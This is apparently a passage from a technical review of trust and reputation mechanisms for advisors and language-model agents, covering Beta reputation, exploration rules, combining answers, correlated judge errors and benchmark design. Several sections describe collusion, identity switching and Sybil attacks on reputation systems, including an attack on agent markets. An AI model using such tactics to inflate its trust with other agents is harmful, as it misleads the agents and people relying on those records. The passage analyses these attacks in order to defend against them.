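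Colluding agents can also combine false reports with honest dealings. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, earned partly by rating each other and partly through honest sales. The buyer became suspicious just before paying. Giving more weight to reports about valuable transactions, which the Beta system allows, would make it harder to build a reputation through cheap sales. A system for filtering advice could similarly give more weight to results from situations where mistakes have serious consequences.

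### Discarding a bad name

A bad reputation deters an agent only if the agent has to keep its name. Under the Beta formula, an advisor with 3 successes and 9 failures has a reputation of 0.29. If it returns under a new name, it starts again at 0.50. The designer can remove this gain by giving newcomers a lower starting reputation. If every record starts with the equivalent of one success and three failures, the advisor scores 0.25 under either name. But an honest newcomer then starts at 0.25 too.

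*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) shows that poor treatment of newcomers is hard to avoid when people can change their names at will. Friedman and Resnick analyse a game in which a large number of players repeatedly meet at random and can take a new name at any time. Players can sustain a good deal of cooperation if newcomers accept poor treatment from established players, because this makes a new name unattractive to anyone with a good reputation to lose. Friedman and Resnick proved that no equilibrium can sustain significantly more cooperation than this one, assuming that players stay in the game for a limited time and that each occasionally misbehaves by mistake.

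It therefore matters how easily agents can get new names. An entry fee lets agents trust newcomers at once, but it keeps out those that expect to gain little. Friedman and Resnick also consider free names that cannot be replaced, issued by an authority that gives each participant only one. Jøsang and Ismail assume that agents cannot change identity. For programs, a fixed identity requires a name tied to something hard to copy, such as a legally responsible owner.

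### Using many names at once

In a Sybil attack, one participant creates many identities, which can act as witnesses for one another. This can defeat methods that handle individual liars well.

TRAVOS gives little weight to any one unknown witness, but many of them together can outweigh the advisee's own experience. Suppose an advisor has failed both times the advisee tried it, so the advisee estimates its chance of success at 0.25. The advisor then creates 100 new witnesses, and each reports 1,000 successes and no failures. TRAVOS reduces each report to about 1.1 successes and 0.4 failures. Together, the reduced reports raise the estimate to 0.72 and make the advisee much more confident in it.

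EigenTrust has a different weakness in how it treats newcomers. To give them a chance, its simulated version made 10% of downloads from peers with zero trust. An attacker with thousands of identities could fill most of this group, discard each identity after sending one fake file, and leave honest newcomers with almost no chance of being chosen. Kamvar and colleagues suggest making each new participant solve a puzzle that computers cannot solve, such as reading distorted text. This may slow down an attacker in a network of people, but it does not suit a network whose honest members are programs.

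In *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved that no symmetric reputation function can be Sybil-proof. Traupman explains that a function is symmetric if relabelling the agents leaves the reputations unchanged, which means that reputations depend only on the pattern of ratings.

Informally, a symmetric function fails because an attacker can copy the whole network. The attacker creates a fake identity for every agent and has the fakes rate one another exactly as the real agents do. A symmetric function gives each fake the same score as the agent it copies, so the attacker controls an identity that scores as high as the most trusted agent.

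The theorem assumes that ratings stay fixed while the system calculates the scores, and that agents can freely create identities and ratings between them. It does not apply to asymmetric functions, which measure trust from a particular starting point. One such function treats ratings as pipes and measures how much trust can flow from the advisee to each agent. If the advisee and the agents it trusts can pass at most 0.3 to an attacker, the attacker's fake identities cannot receive more than 0.3 through the attacker, whatever they report about one another. However, an honest advisor gets no trust if no chain of ratings connects it to the advisee.

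Asymmetry alone does not stop an agent from gaining trust by creating extra identities. EigenTrust with pre-trusted peers is asymmetric, but in the small network described earlier, the pre-trusted peer only limits this gain. M would have 3.4% of the trust if it acted alone and rated nobody. By creating N and exchanging ratings with it, M raises its own share to 8.4% and gets another 6.7% for N.

Later work has mostly tried to limit what attackers can gain. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) proposes stricter requirements than Cheng and Friedman's, aimed at the most profitable attacks. *MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) examines the trade-offs in building a system that resists Sybil attacks, needs no trusted authority and suits many uses. The system is meant to tolerate such attacks by limiting what attackers gain from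 them.

*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* gives a guarantee about losses instead of scores. Its protocol limits the damage each malicious or incompetent user can do. In the worst case, the loss per user grows more slowly than the number of interactions, so the average loss per interaction shrinks, as it does for an advisee with low regret. The guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, even if different groups have incompatible preferences. This suits advice because agents with different goals can reasonably disagree about which advisor is best.

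### Reputation among language-model agents

Markets in which language-model agents hire one another face the same problems. Xia and Wang describe several proposals from 2025. Hu and Rong compared the trust mechanisms in three emerging standards for communication and payment between agents. Qi and others gave each agent a list of skill ratings and an overall reputation. Wang and others looked for a trust mechanism that remains stable as agents adopt new and hostile strategies. Xia and Wang study a case where the system does not need to judge witnesses.

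Whether an agent needs to judge the honesty of the agents that report an outcome depends on who checks that outcome. In AppWorld, a program tests whether an agent has completed its task, and the record of that test is equally good evidence whoever passes it on. The same applies to payments that either arrive or do not, and to code that passes or fails a set of tests. No program can settle whether a summary, translation or other piece of writing is good, so for these the system has to rely on the opinions of other agents and guard against lies and collusion.

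When outcomes have been checked, the advisee doesn't need a witness's judgement, but it still has to find the records. Xia and Wang note that the agents passing on these records can withhold some. Even if the records are genuine, an advisor that shows only its successes gains as much from them as it would from references in FIRE. The advisee therefore needs a complete log, or at least a count of all attempts.

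Checking outcomes also doesn't prevent agents from changing or multiplying their identities. Xia and Wang tested both tactics with the attack in which success at note-taking earns trust for phone tasks. An attacker that dropped a bad record and returned under a new name won the phone tasks with 8 note-taking successes, though one would have been enough. The attack also worked when 24 successes were divided among as many as six identities. Checking outcomes didn't help because every success was real and none of the new names had a failed phone task on its record.

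Even a complete and checked record of advice can prove only that an agent followed a suggestion and then completed its task, not that the suggestion helped. A strong agent may succeed despite mediocre advice, and its record would make the advisor look better than it is. To correct for this, the record would need to include how well the agent does on similar tasks without the advisor.

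## When to ask, when to check and how to combine answers

Suppose an advisee estimates that an advisor's next suggestion has a 70% chance of being right. It still has to decide whether to ask this advisor or a less familiar one, whether the answer is worth its price, whom to follow if another advisor disagrees, and whether to check the answer before acting on it. These decisions also depend on how serious a mistake would be and how many similar problems lie ahead, neither of which a trust value measures.

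### Giving an advisor another chance

An advisor that starts with a bad answer may never get to give a second one. Suppose advisor C succeeds 60% of the time and advisor D 40%. The advisee tries each of them once, then always follows the one with the higher average. There is a 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% chance that C fails its trial and D succeeds. C's average is then 0, while D's one success keeps its average above 0, so the advisee sends every later question to D, the worse advisor.

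Optimistic choice avoids this trap by giving little-tested advisors a bonus. A standard version, UCB1, ranks advisors by an upper confidence bound:

score = average success rate + *k* √(ln *t* / *n*)

Here *n* is the number of times the advisee has used this advisor, *t* is the number of times it has used any advisor, and *k* sets the size of the bonus. Suppose C has succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts and D has failed in its only one. With *k* = 1, C scores 0.70 + 0.39 = 1.09 and D scores 0 + 1.74 = 1.74, so the advisee asks D next. If D fails twice more, its score drops to 1.02 and the advisee goes back to C. D's bonus then grows slowly while it is not being used. If C keeps succeeding 70% of the time, the advisee tries D again after seven more questions.

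Thompson sampling gets a similar result through random sampling. The advisee draws one plausible success rate at random from each advisor's Beta distribution and picks the advisor with the highest draw. A little-tested advisor has a wide distribution, so its draw is sometimes the highest. *MADDM* (2023), a method for hiring paid advisors, uses this technique.

*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that the regret of always following the best average can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Under its assumptions, the regret of an optimistic rule grows only slightly faster than the square root of that number.

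They also tested whether language models explore without such a rule. A model passed each of 50 arithmetic questions to one of two peers, one right 60% of the time and the other 50%. Before each choice it saw both peers' records and a reminder that a peer with few attempts might be underexplored. In 30 runs each, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 tended to settle on one peer within the first few rounds and stay with it, even when it was the worse one. GPT-5 explored somewhat more than the other two. All three models are now old.

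A further test helps explain the failure by showing that the Qwen model could act on UCB1 scores but could not reliably calculate them. The test used peers that were right 60% and 40% of the time, and the model ended up relying on the worse one in 50% of runs. This fell to 23.3% when the researchers gave it the UCB1 formula, and to zero when a calculator worked out the scores for it.

Choi and colleagues therefore built MACE, which chooses peers for the models. Its bonus depends on features of the current exchange, such as how much the peer's answer differs from the agent's own, so a peer with a long record elsewhere can still get a bonus for being untested in this kind of situation. In one test, GPT-5 and three small models answered hard science questions and could revise their answers after consulting a peer. After a learning phase, their average accuracy was 57.6% with MACE, 46.0% when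 they chose peers themselves and 43.9% when they chose at random. The weaker models seem to have benefited rather than GPT-5, which scored 66.7% with MACE and 70.7% with random choice at the end of the learning phase.

In a test where each agent held a different piece of the evidence, a very small exploration bonus led to more regret than random choice, while a large one kept agents testing peers they already knew enough about. Exploration helps little when the peers are equally good. With five copies of the same model, MACE reduced regret only slightly.

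### When caution is better

A bonus for uncertainty is worthwhile only if the advisee can use what it learns. Suppose a familiar advisor succeeds 60% of the time, and the advisee estimates a newcomer's success rate at 50% because it knows nothing about them. Trying the newcomer once loses 0.1 successes on average. The trial has a 50% chance of succeeding, in which case the estimate rises to 67% and the advisee switches, gaining 0.067 successes per later decision. Averaged over both outcomes, the gain is 0.033 per later decision, so the trial is worthwhile if more than three decisions follow.

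Cautious choice means ranking advisors by a lower confidence bound, which is the estimate minus a penalty for uncertainty, as Qiao's system does. It suits a decision that the advisee cannot repeat or undo, where nothing it learns will be useful later. It also protects against choosing an advisor who ranks highest only by luck.

Qiao's rule can permanently exclude good newcomers. To avoid this, the advisee can choose advisors optimistically when mistakes have minor consequences and cautiously when they have serious ones, provided that advisors behave the same way in both cases.

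### Who starts the exchange

In Nunes and Oliveira's traffic experiment, advisees asked for help when their scores fell behind. But a beginner may not notice that it is about to make a serious mistake. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, gave the decision to the advisor instead. A trained teacher watched a student play and could suggest only a limited number of moves. They compared four ways of spending this budget:

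- Early advising uses it all at the start, when the student knows least.
- Importance advising saves it for states where the teacher's best and worst action values are far apart.
- Mistake correcting also requires the student to announce its move, and the teacher speaks up only if the move is wrong.
- Predictive advising replaces the announcement with the teacher's guess, based on the student's past moves.

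In Pac-Man the budget was 1,000 suggestions, about half the number of moves in one well-played game. Using them all at the start (early advising) did not significantly help the stronger of two kinds of student, but the other three methods all sped up its learning. Correcting mistakes worked best. Predictive advising came second when the teacher could guess 86% of the student's moves. In a driving task where teachers guessed only about half the moves, it did no better than early advising. Some weaker teachers also helped stronger students, who went on to outperform them. These results are somewhat biased towards importance-based methods, because Torrey and Taylor tried ten thresholds for each pair of agents and reported the best.

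How the student explored affected how much it gained. If its initial action values were high, it kept trying untested actions and was slow to repeat the ones its teacher had suggested. The experiments therefore used low initial values.

The best method needed the teacher's knowledge of which states mattered and the student's knowledge of what it was about to do. It also needed a teacher that had already mastered the task. In da Silva and colleagues' later system for groups of learners, both agents helped decide when advice was given. Other researchers continued to study advice requested by the student, as in *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty* (2020).

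### Putting a price on asking

Asmar and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Learning to Trust*, treat asking as one more action that the advisee can take, with its own cost. Their agent cannot see the full state of its environment, so it keeps a probability for every possible state. It also keeps a probability for each type of advisor it might be dealing with. The types differ in a number λ, which sets how strongly an advisor favours good actions:

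P(advisor suggests action σ in state *s*) ∝ exp(λ Q(*s*,σ))

If three actions have values of 5, 4 and 3, an advisor with λ = 0 suggests each a third of the time. With λ = 1 the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%, and with λ = 5 the advisor suggests the best action 99% of the time. The agent considers five types of advisor, with λ equal to 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10.

After taking action *a*, observing *o* and hearing suggestion σ, the agent updates both sets of beliefs together by Bayes' rule:

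new belief(*s′*,λ) ∝ P(*o* | *a*,*s′*) × P(σ | *s′*,λ) × predicted belief(*s′*,λ)

The predicted belief is the probability of that state and advisor type before the new evidence, allowing for the effects of the action.

A simplified example shows why an agent should update its beliefs about the target and about its advisor together. The agent is chasing a target that it thinks is to the north with 80% probability and to the south with 20%. Its advisor is equally likely to be good, naming the right direction 90% of the time, or random. If the advisor suggests south, the surprising suggestion is evidence both that the target is to the south and that the advisor is random. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the target is to the south rises from 20% to 37%, and the probability that the advisor is good falls from 50% to 34%.

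The agent can also allow for advisors that change type. In one version, the advisor has a 5% chance of doing so at each step.

Asmar and Kochenderfer tested the method on two standard problems. In Tag, the agent has to catch a moving target that it usually cannot see. In RockSample, a rover has to find out which rocks are valuable and collect them. When a fairly poor advisor (λ = 1) made a suggestion at every step in Tag, an agent that always obeyed averaged −13.7 points per trial, worse than the −10.7 averaged by an agent without advice. An agent that learned the advisor's type averaged −8.0, the same as one that knew it from the start.

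In the next test, the agent received suggestions only if it asked. Asking used up a turn, during which the target kept moving. The table compares a random advisor with an excellent one (λ = 10).

| Agent in Tag | Asks, random advisor | Points, random advisor | Asks, excellent advisor | Points, excellent advisor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Never asks | 0 | −10.77 | 0 | −10.77 |
| Assumes a good advisor (λ = 5) | 21.57 | −15.01 | 3.19 | −7.05 |
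| Learns, assumes a fixed type | 0.33 | −11.28 | 3.01 | −7.06 |
| Learns, allows for change | 5.75 | −12.64 | 2.80 | −7.17 |

The agent that assumed a fixed type soon stopped asking the random advisor. It lost only about half a point per trial finding out that the advisor was useless. The agent that allowed for change kept checking the advisor. It adapted faster when the advisor's quality did change, but a 5% chance of change per step was too high for it to form a precise estimate. It forgot most of what it had learned within about 33 steps, roughly the length of a trial.

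In RockSample, where each question reduced the score by one point, neither learning agent ever asked, even when the advisor was excellent. An agent that simply assumed its advisor was good asked 2.65 times per trial and scored 11.8, compared with 10.2 for agents that did not ask. Asmar and Kochenderfer describe the learning agents' decision not to ask as rational given the penalty. But an agent that never asks cannot find out that its advisor is excellent. An advisee that abandons an advisor after one bad answer has the same problem. A first question that loses more points than it gains in one trial may still be worth asking if the agent expects many more trials.

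The method does not need an exact model of the advisor. In Tag, it helped even when the advisor was a simple sensor that gave directions only when the target was near certain walls. It does need a model of the environment and of the value of each action. It also assumes that the advisor's quality is the same in all states, so an advisor that is good in light traffic and bad in heavy traffic would seem to keep changing in quality. A designer could define types by their quality in each situation, but there would then be many more types to consider.

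### Adding up conflicting answers

An advisee that asks several advisors can combine their answers by adding log-odds. On a yes-or-no question, an advisor that is right with probability *p* contributes

ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)]

in favour of its answer. The advisee adds the contributions for "yes" and subtracts those for "no". If it already had reason to favour one answer, it adds the log-odds of that too.

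Suppose both answers are equally likely at first. One advisor with an accuracy of 0.9 says yes, and two independent advisors with accuracies of 0.6 say no. The contributions are 2.20 for yes and 2 × 0.41 for no, which leaves 1.39 in favour of yes. That is odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 0.80. A majority vote would have chosen no. Outweighing the advisor with an accuracy of 0.9 would take six advisors with an accuracy of 0.6.

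An advisor with an accuracy of 0.5 contributes nothing, and one that is usually wrong contributes a negative amount, as with signed trust. The advisee should therefore use each advisor's accuracy in its current situation. Suppose advisors A and B from the traffic example are asked a yes-or-no question in a jam, and A says yes while B says no. Using their success rates as accuracies, the probability of yes is 0.67 with their overall accuracies of 0.78 and 0.64, but the probability of no is 0.90 with their heavy-traffic accuracies of 0.3 and 0.8.

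When there are more than two options, even a mediocre advisor can provide strong evidence. Suppose there are eight possible actions and a mistaken advisor is equally likely to suggest any of the seven wrong ones. Two independent advisors that are right half the time recommend one action, and a third that is right 80% of the time recommends another. The pair's choice is best with probability 0.59, and the third advisor's with probability 0.34. The pair's agreement counts for so much because two mistaken advisors would rarely choose the same wrong action.

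### When advisors share their mistakes

These calculations assume that advisors make mistakes independently. If the two advisors with accuracies of 0.6 are copies of each other, the second adds no information, so the advisee should count them once. This raises the probability that the advisor with an accuracy of 0.9 is right from 0.80 to 0.86. Treating copies as independent causes a larger error when all the advisors agree. When ten advisors with accuracies of 0.6 are unanimous, they are right 98% of the time if they are independent but only 60% of the time if they are copies.

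Language models fall between these extremes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured shared errors among models acting as judges, which had to pick the better of two responses. They convert the average correlation between judges' errors, ρ, into an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

Their main group of ten judges consisted of five small models, each with two prompts. The correlation was 0.21, so the ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. By this formula, no number of judges with that correlation could be worth more than 1/0.21, or about 4.8, independent judges.

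More accurate judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have, and the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that errors were more correlated among accurate models, and among models with the same developer or base architecture. However, Hossain and colleagues found nearly the same correlation between leading models from different companies (0.42) as between models from one company (0.40), so asking a model from another company doesn't guarantee an independent opinion.

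Errors by leading models and small ones were only weakly correlated (0.07). Adding five small-model judges to six leading ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But a majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. The small models added new evidence, but the majority vote counted them equally with much more accurate judges. Weighting each vote by the log-odds that the judge is correct would reduce this problem.

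In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the multiple-choice questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, and the study attributes the vote's lower score to these shared errors. However, a vote that counts weak and strong models equally can do worse than the best model even without shared errors.

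An advisee can estimate shared errors only if it knows the right answers to some questions. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of these questions to measure the judges' accuracy and how much their errors overlap, and then choosing a voting method. Special corrections are not always necessary, since their selection program chose an ordinary majority vote on each of eight other datasets.

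### CLUE and the panel of experts

*Should I Trust You?* (Love, Ajoodha and Rosman, 2021) combines several of these ideas in CLUE, a method for learners advised by unreliable experts. The learner keeps a Beta record for each expert. After every trial, it uses its own action values to judge whether the expert's advice was right. It combines the experts' suggestions by Bayes' rule, assuming that the experts err independently, and follows the leading suggestion with a probability equal to its chance of being best. If that chance is below a threshold, the learner acts on its own.

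The printed formula appears to omit a factor. It assigns an expert's full probability of error to each wrong action, when it should divide that probability among them. With eight actions, it would treat an expert that is right half the time as no better than chance. The researchers state that with one expert the method simply follows that expert's reliability, but this is true only if the division is included.

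Love and colleagues tested CLUE in 100 random environments with 1,024 states and eight actions each. CLUE learned faster with one expert that was always right than a learner without advice did, but more slowly than a learner that obeyed every suggestion. When the expert was always wrong, the obedient learner did very badly, while CLUE performed almost as if it had no expert. CLUE learned faster with a panel of seven experts, whose reliability ranged from 0 to 1, than with the single expert that was always right.

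CLUE ranked all seven experts correctly, but its reliability estimates were too close to the middle. It gave the perfect expert 0.82 and the worst 0.11. A likely reason is that the learner judged much of the advice early, when its own action values were poor.

The method assumes that an expert is equally reliable in every state. This may be false, as in the researchers' example of a care robot, where nurses and orderlies know different things. The researchers also point out that a malicious expert could give good advice when little is at stake and bad advice when a lot is. An advisee that tests newcomers only on low-stakes decisions would be vulnerable to such an expert.

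### When a check is worth its price

Instead of asking more advisors, an advisee can check an answer before using it, for example by running a test or solving part of the problem on its own. The value of a check is how much it reduces the expected loss from the decision. A check has no value if none of its possible results would change the decision.

Suppose the advisee loses 10 by following wrong advice, nothing by following correct advice, and 2 by choosing a safe alternative. It should follow the advice if there is less than a 20% chance that the advice is wrong. At a 10% chance, following it has an expected loss of 1. A perfect check would let the advisee switch to the safe alternative whenever the advice was wrong, which lowers the expected loss to 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, so checking can reduce the expected loss by up to 0.8.

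Now suppose the check is unreliable, raising an alarm for 60% of wrong answers and 40% of right ones. An alarm increases the chance of an error from 10% to 14%, and no alarm lowers it to 7%. Both are below 20%, so the advisee follows the advice either way, and the check has no value even though it changes the advisee's beliefs.

A perfect check is most valuable for advisors near the threshold. It is worth 1.6 if the advice has a 20% chance of being wrong, but only 0.16 if the chance is 2%. At a 90% chance of error, it is worth only 0.2, because the advisee would choose the safe alternative anyway. The same reasoning applies to paying for advice. As *MADDM* points out, it makes no sense to spend $100 on advisors for a decision worth $10.

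These figures cover a single decision. A check also adds a result to the advisor's record, which may improve later decisions. The advisee can therefore check less often as it learns that an advisor is reliable.

Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measured how memory of earlier games affected checking in teams of language models that had to agree on a password. Checking a teammate's part cost one coin, and submitting a wrong password eliminated the agent that submitted it. If nobody submitted a password, the game eliminated an agent at random. With a teammate that was always right, Claude Opus 4.6 made 4.9 checks per game without memory and 1.3 with it. GPT-5.1's checks fell from 2.8 to 0.4, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's barely changed, from 6.2 to 5.7.

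After a single failure in the first game, GPT-5.1 made 1.2 checks in the later games and Gemini 3.1 Pro made 2.8 instead of 0.6, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked as little as it did with a perfect teammate. When a teammate failed twice in a row, 57% of Sonnet's checks went to that teammate, compared with 24% when the two failures were far apart.

Constant checking did not make the teams safer. The model that never learned to trust its teammates had the worst results whenever a teammate sometimes failed, and 99% of its deaths came from the penalty for indecision. This result depends on the game's heavy penalty for delay, and some conditions had only five runs per model.

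### How well language models make these decisions

To judge whether a model checks too much, we need to know the best decision. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, built 324 scenarios in which the best decision can be calculated exactly. In each one, a model makes three decisions about an imperfect partner, such as whether to rely on it, test it, help it or do the work another way. The instructions give the model all the relevant probabilities and costs.

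In one scenario, a partner does a job in domain X, then one in domain Y, then another in X. In each domain, it independently has a 70% chance of starting in a good state. It succeeds 90% of the time in a good state and 30% of the time in a bad one. After the first job, a software update has a 40% chance of resetting its state in X, with good and bad equally likely. For the last job, the model can delegate to the partner and lose 12 if the partner fails, or use a guaranteed backup and lose 3.5.

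If the partner succeeds at the first job, the probability that it is in a good state in X rises to 0.875. Allowing for the update lowers this to

0.6 × 0.875 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.725

The partner's chance of success in the last job is then 0.735, so delegating has an expected cost of 12 × 0.265 = 3.18, which is less than the cost of the backup. If the partner had failed at the first job, the expected cost of delegating would be 5.88, and the backup would be better.

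The job in Y makes no difference, because the partner's states in the two domains are independent. An advisee with global trust would count a failure in Y against the partner everywhere. If it treated that failure as evidence about X, its estimate of success would fall from 0.735 to 0.46, and it would pay for a backup it didn't need. Chu and Huang tested for this kind of mistake with five pairs of histories, one from this scenario, in which the evidence differed but the best decision was the same. Five of the seven models got all five pairs right, and the other two missed one each.

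The models had more trouble deciding when to look for evidence. The table shows how often they made all three decisions correctly in the 324 scenarios, along with their opening decisions in three smaller groups.

| Model | All three decisions right | Unneeded tests, of 32 | Useful tests skipped, of 42 | Chose to learn when it paid, of 15 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 0 | 0 | 15 |
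| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 26 | 0 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 13 | 4 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 29 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 21 | 8 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 14 | 5 | 3 |

DeepSeek's and Qwen's overall scores understate their judgement, because an answer in an unreadable format counted as an error and ended the scenario. Each model attempted each scenario only once, so small differences in score may be due to chance.

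Six models bought a total of 108 unnecessary tests. Of these, 61 could not have reduced later costs. Others saved less on average than they cost. In one case, six models paid 0.30 for a test that saved an average of 0.046.

Yet some of the same models missed chances to learn from ordinary work. In a route-planning scenario, the model could reserve the routes suggested by two advisors or rely on one. Reserving both had a slightly lower immediate cost (1.837 versus 1.860), but the outcome would show only whether at least one route had worked, not which advisor to trust next time. Over all three decisions, the expected cost was 8.68 for relying on one advisor and 9.28 for starting with both.

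Sonnet chose the immediate saving in 14 of the 15 scenarios of this kind. Chu and Huang could compare seven of these with versions that offered the information as a paid audit, and Sonnet bought the audit in all seven. It seems to have recognised the value of information when the scenario labelled it as a check, but not when the information came from choosing whom to rely on.

Better estimates of the partner's reliability did not solve these problems. In 24 scenarios, the researchers gave the models the exact probability of each of the partner's possible states. In decisions with the same history, Luna corrected four earlier mistakes but made three new ones, and Haiku corrected six but made five new ones.

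## How to test whether the trust mechanism works

Chu and Huang's benchmark showed that an agent with accurate estimates of a partner's reliability can still make poor decisions. A designer who measures only the agent's final results can't tell whether a bad score comes from the trust estimates, from how the agent used them or from the advice itself, so it is better to test these three separately.

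| Question | What to measure | What to compare with |
|---|---|---|
| Does the record identify the good advisor? | How often it ranks the best advisor first | Global trust, a shuffled record |
| Does the agent consult that advisor more? | The share of its questions that go to that advisor | Random choice, a shuffled record |
| Do the agent's results improve? | Its score on the task | No advice, equal weighting, the best single advisor, global trust, a shuffled record |

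If agents using the trust mechanism do better than agents with no advice, that shows only that the advice helped. Comparing the mechanism with equal weighting, by random choice or majority vote, shows how much of the gain comes from having several suggestions. The best single advisor, chosen in hindsight, is a harder standard, and a mechanism that beats it does more than find one good source. A comparison with global trust isolates the benefit of keeping separate records for each situation. If the mechanism works just as well when the stored numbers are shuffled so that they belong to the wrong advisors, the benefit comes from a side effect of having a record, such as less exploration.

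*Decision making matters* (Jelenc, Hermoso and colleagues, 2013) gave an early argument for testing trust models separately from the decisions agents make with them. Earlier testbeds, including the Agent Reputation and Trust testbed, judged a trust model by how well an agent did with it. But the agent also needed a rule for choosing partners, which the testbed's designers usually supplied. Even with the same rule, agents using different trust models may soon choose different partners and then learn from different evidence. Jelenc and colleagues built a testbed that can give every model the same experiences and reports, and score only the accuracy of its trust values. When they tested five well-known models with two rules for choosing partners, the choice of rule affected how well the models performed.

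### How the comparison changes the result

The Σ-Mem study shows how much the conclusion about a trust mechanism can depend on what it is compared with. Feng and colleagues tested their reliability record on six benchmarks outside its training material, with three small models as advisors. When the system chose an advisor from the record alone, without reading the answers, it was right about 60.7% of the time.

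| Method | Questions right |
|---|---:|
| Random advisor | 54.9% |
| Best single advisor | 57.5% |
| Majority vote | 59.1% |
| Choice by record | 60.7% |
| Best advisor for each part of the tests, chosen in hindsight | 60.8% |

Using the record gains 5.8 points over random choice but only 1.6 over a majority vote. Feng and colleagues also had five other models read the answers and pick one without the record. Three of the five did worse than the majority vote, so a gain over one of those three alone would have proved little. The record had an advantage that most advisees lack, because it was updated after each question with whether every advisor had been right, including those not chosen.

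### Reversing which peer is right

An agent can do well without using its record of its peers if it can recognise good answers by reading them. *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that separates using the record from recognising good answers. A language model answered a question after seeing two peers' answers to it and to five earlier questions. One peer was always right and the other always wrong, but the history did not mark which answers were right, so the model had to work that out.

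Zhou and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen 2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B, by rewarding them for correct final answers. On the test question, they then made the peer with the perfect history wrong and the other peer right. An agent that always followed the record would score zero, while an agent that ignored it would score the same as before. In a further test, both peers were wrong. The table gives the trained models' accuracy when they could also read the peers' reasoning on the current question. Math500 is a set of mathematics problems, and LiveCode is a set of coding problems.

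| Model and test | No peers | Usual peers | Peers reversed | Both peers wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen, Math500 | 64.9% | 86.5% | 81.1% | 48.7% |
| Llama, Math500 | 37.8% | 86.5% | 83.8% | 32.4% |
| Qwen, LiveCode | 63.5% | 86.5% | 89.2% | 32.4% |
| Llama, LiveCode | 43.2% | 83.8% | 85.1% | 20.3% |

The reversal had little effect, so the models must have been judging the current answers and making little use of the history. Qwen's score fell from 86.5% to 81.1%, which is probably a difference of only two questions, because all the published Math500 percentages are consistent with a 37-question test. When the peers gave answers without reasoning, its score fell from 73.0% to 62.2%, so it may have relied slightly more on the history when it had less other information.

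When both peers were wrong, Qwen's accuracy on Math500 fell to 48.7%, from 64.9% without peers. This test measures whether an agent can resist bad advice, not whether it knows whom to trust. Even a perfect record of the peers' reliability would not have helped, because the peer that deserved trust was wrong too. Training also gave the models no reason to reject both peers, since one of the two had always been right.

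### The two-stage remedy

Zhou and colleagues' remedy, Epistemic Context Learning, makes the model assess its peers before it sees the current question. In the first stage, the model reads the history and summarizes how reliable each peer has been. It cannot skip the history because this stage contains nothing else. In the second stage, the model reads the summary in place of the history, along with the question and the peers' answers, and then gives its own answer.

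One version rewards both stages based on the final answer. Another ends the first stage by having the agent name the most trustworthy peer, and rewards that stage with 1 for the right name and 0 for a wrong one. With the peers' reasoning visible, Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy on Math500 rose from 86.5% with one stage to 94.6% with the first version and 100% with the second. On LiveCode, it rose from 86.5% to 91.9% and 100%, respectively. The perfect scores are less impressive because an agent only had to copy the peer that was always right.

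The reward for naming the peer helped only when the stages were separate. Adding it to the one-stage model lowered accuracy on Math500 from 86.5% to 75.7%. Zhou and colleagues explain that the model learned to guess the name from the current answers instead of the history.

The method was also tested on harder questions with four peers. In one set-up, the peers were copies of the same model; one always explained the right answer and three argued for wrong ones. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, seeing the history raised Qwen 3-4B's score from 78.9% to 90.0% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 87.8% to 98.9%. The gains were smaller and less consistent when the peers were ordinary models of different strengths. In that set-up, Gemini 3 Flash fell from 92.5% to 85.0% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Its strongest peer was Gemini 3 Flash itself, so it probably had little to learn.

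In a repeat of the reversal test, the records now affected the models' answers. When the trusted peer gave a wrong answer, Gemini 3 Flash's score fell from 97.8% to 66.7% on MMLU-Pro and from 97.5% to 35.0% on GPQA. GPT-5-mini lost only about 10 points on each, so it seems to have checked the trusted peer's answers more. The models that ignored the history in the original test were different ones, so the remedy alone may not explain the difference between the two tests.

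The results also show that naming the right peer and giving the right answer need separate scores. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen 3-4B named the reliable peer 98.9% of the time. Copying that peer would have given it 98.9% accuracy, but it answered only 90.0% of the questions correctly. On GPQA, where it is harder to tell who was right in the past, Qwen 3-8B named the reliable peer only 40% of the time when it saw answers without reasoning. It answered 75% of the questions correctly when it had named the right peer and 33% when it had not.

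Relying more on the record made the agents more vulnerable when every peer was wrong. Gemini 3 Flash scored 90.0% on GPQA without peers. In this test, it scored 72.5% when it saw no history and 35.0% with the two-stage method. Having it work out its own answer separately raised the two-stage score to 55.0%.

### Saved, fresh and shuffled records

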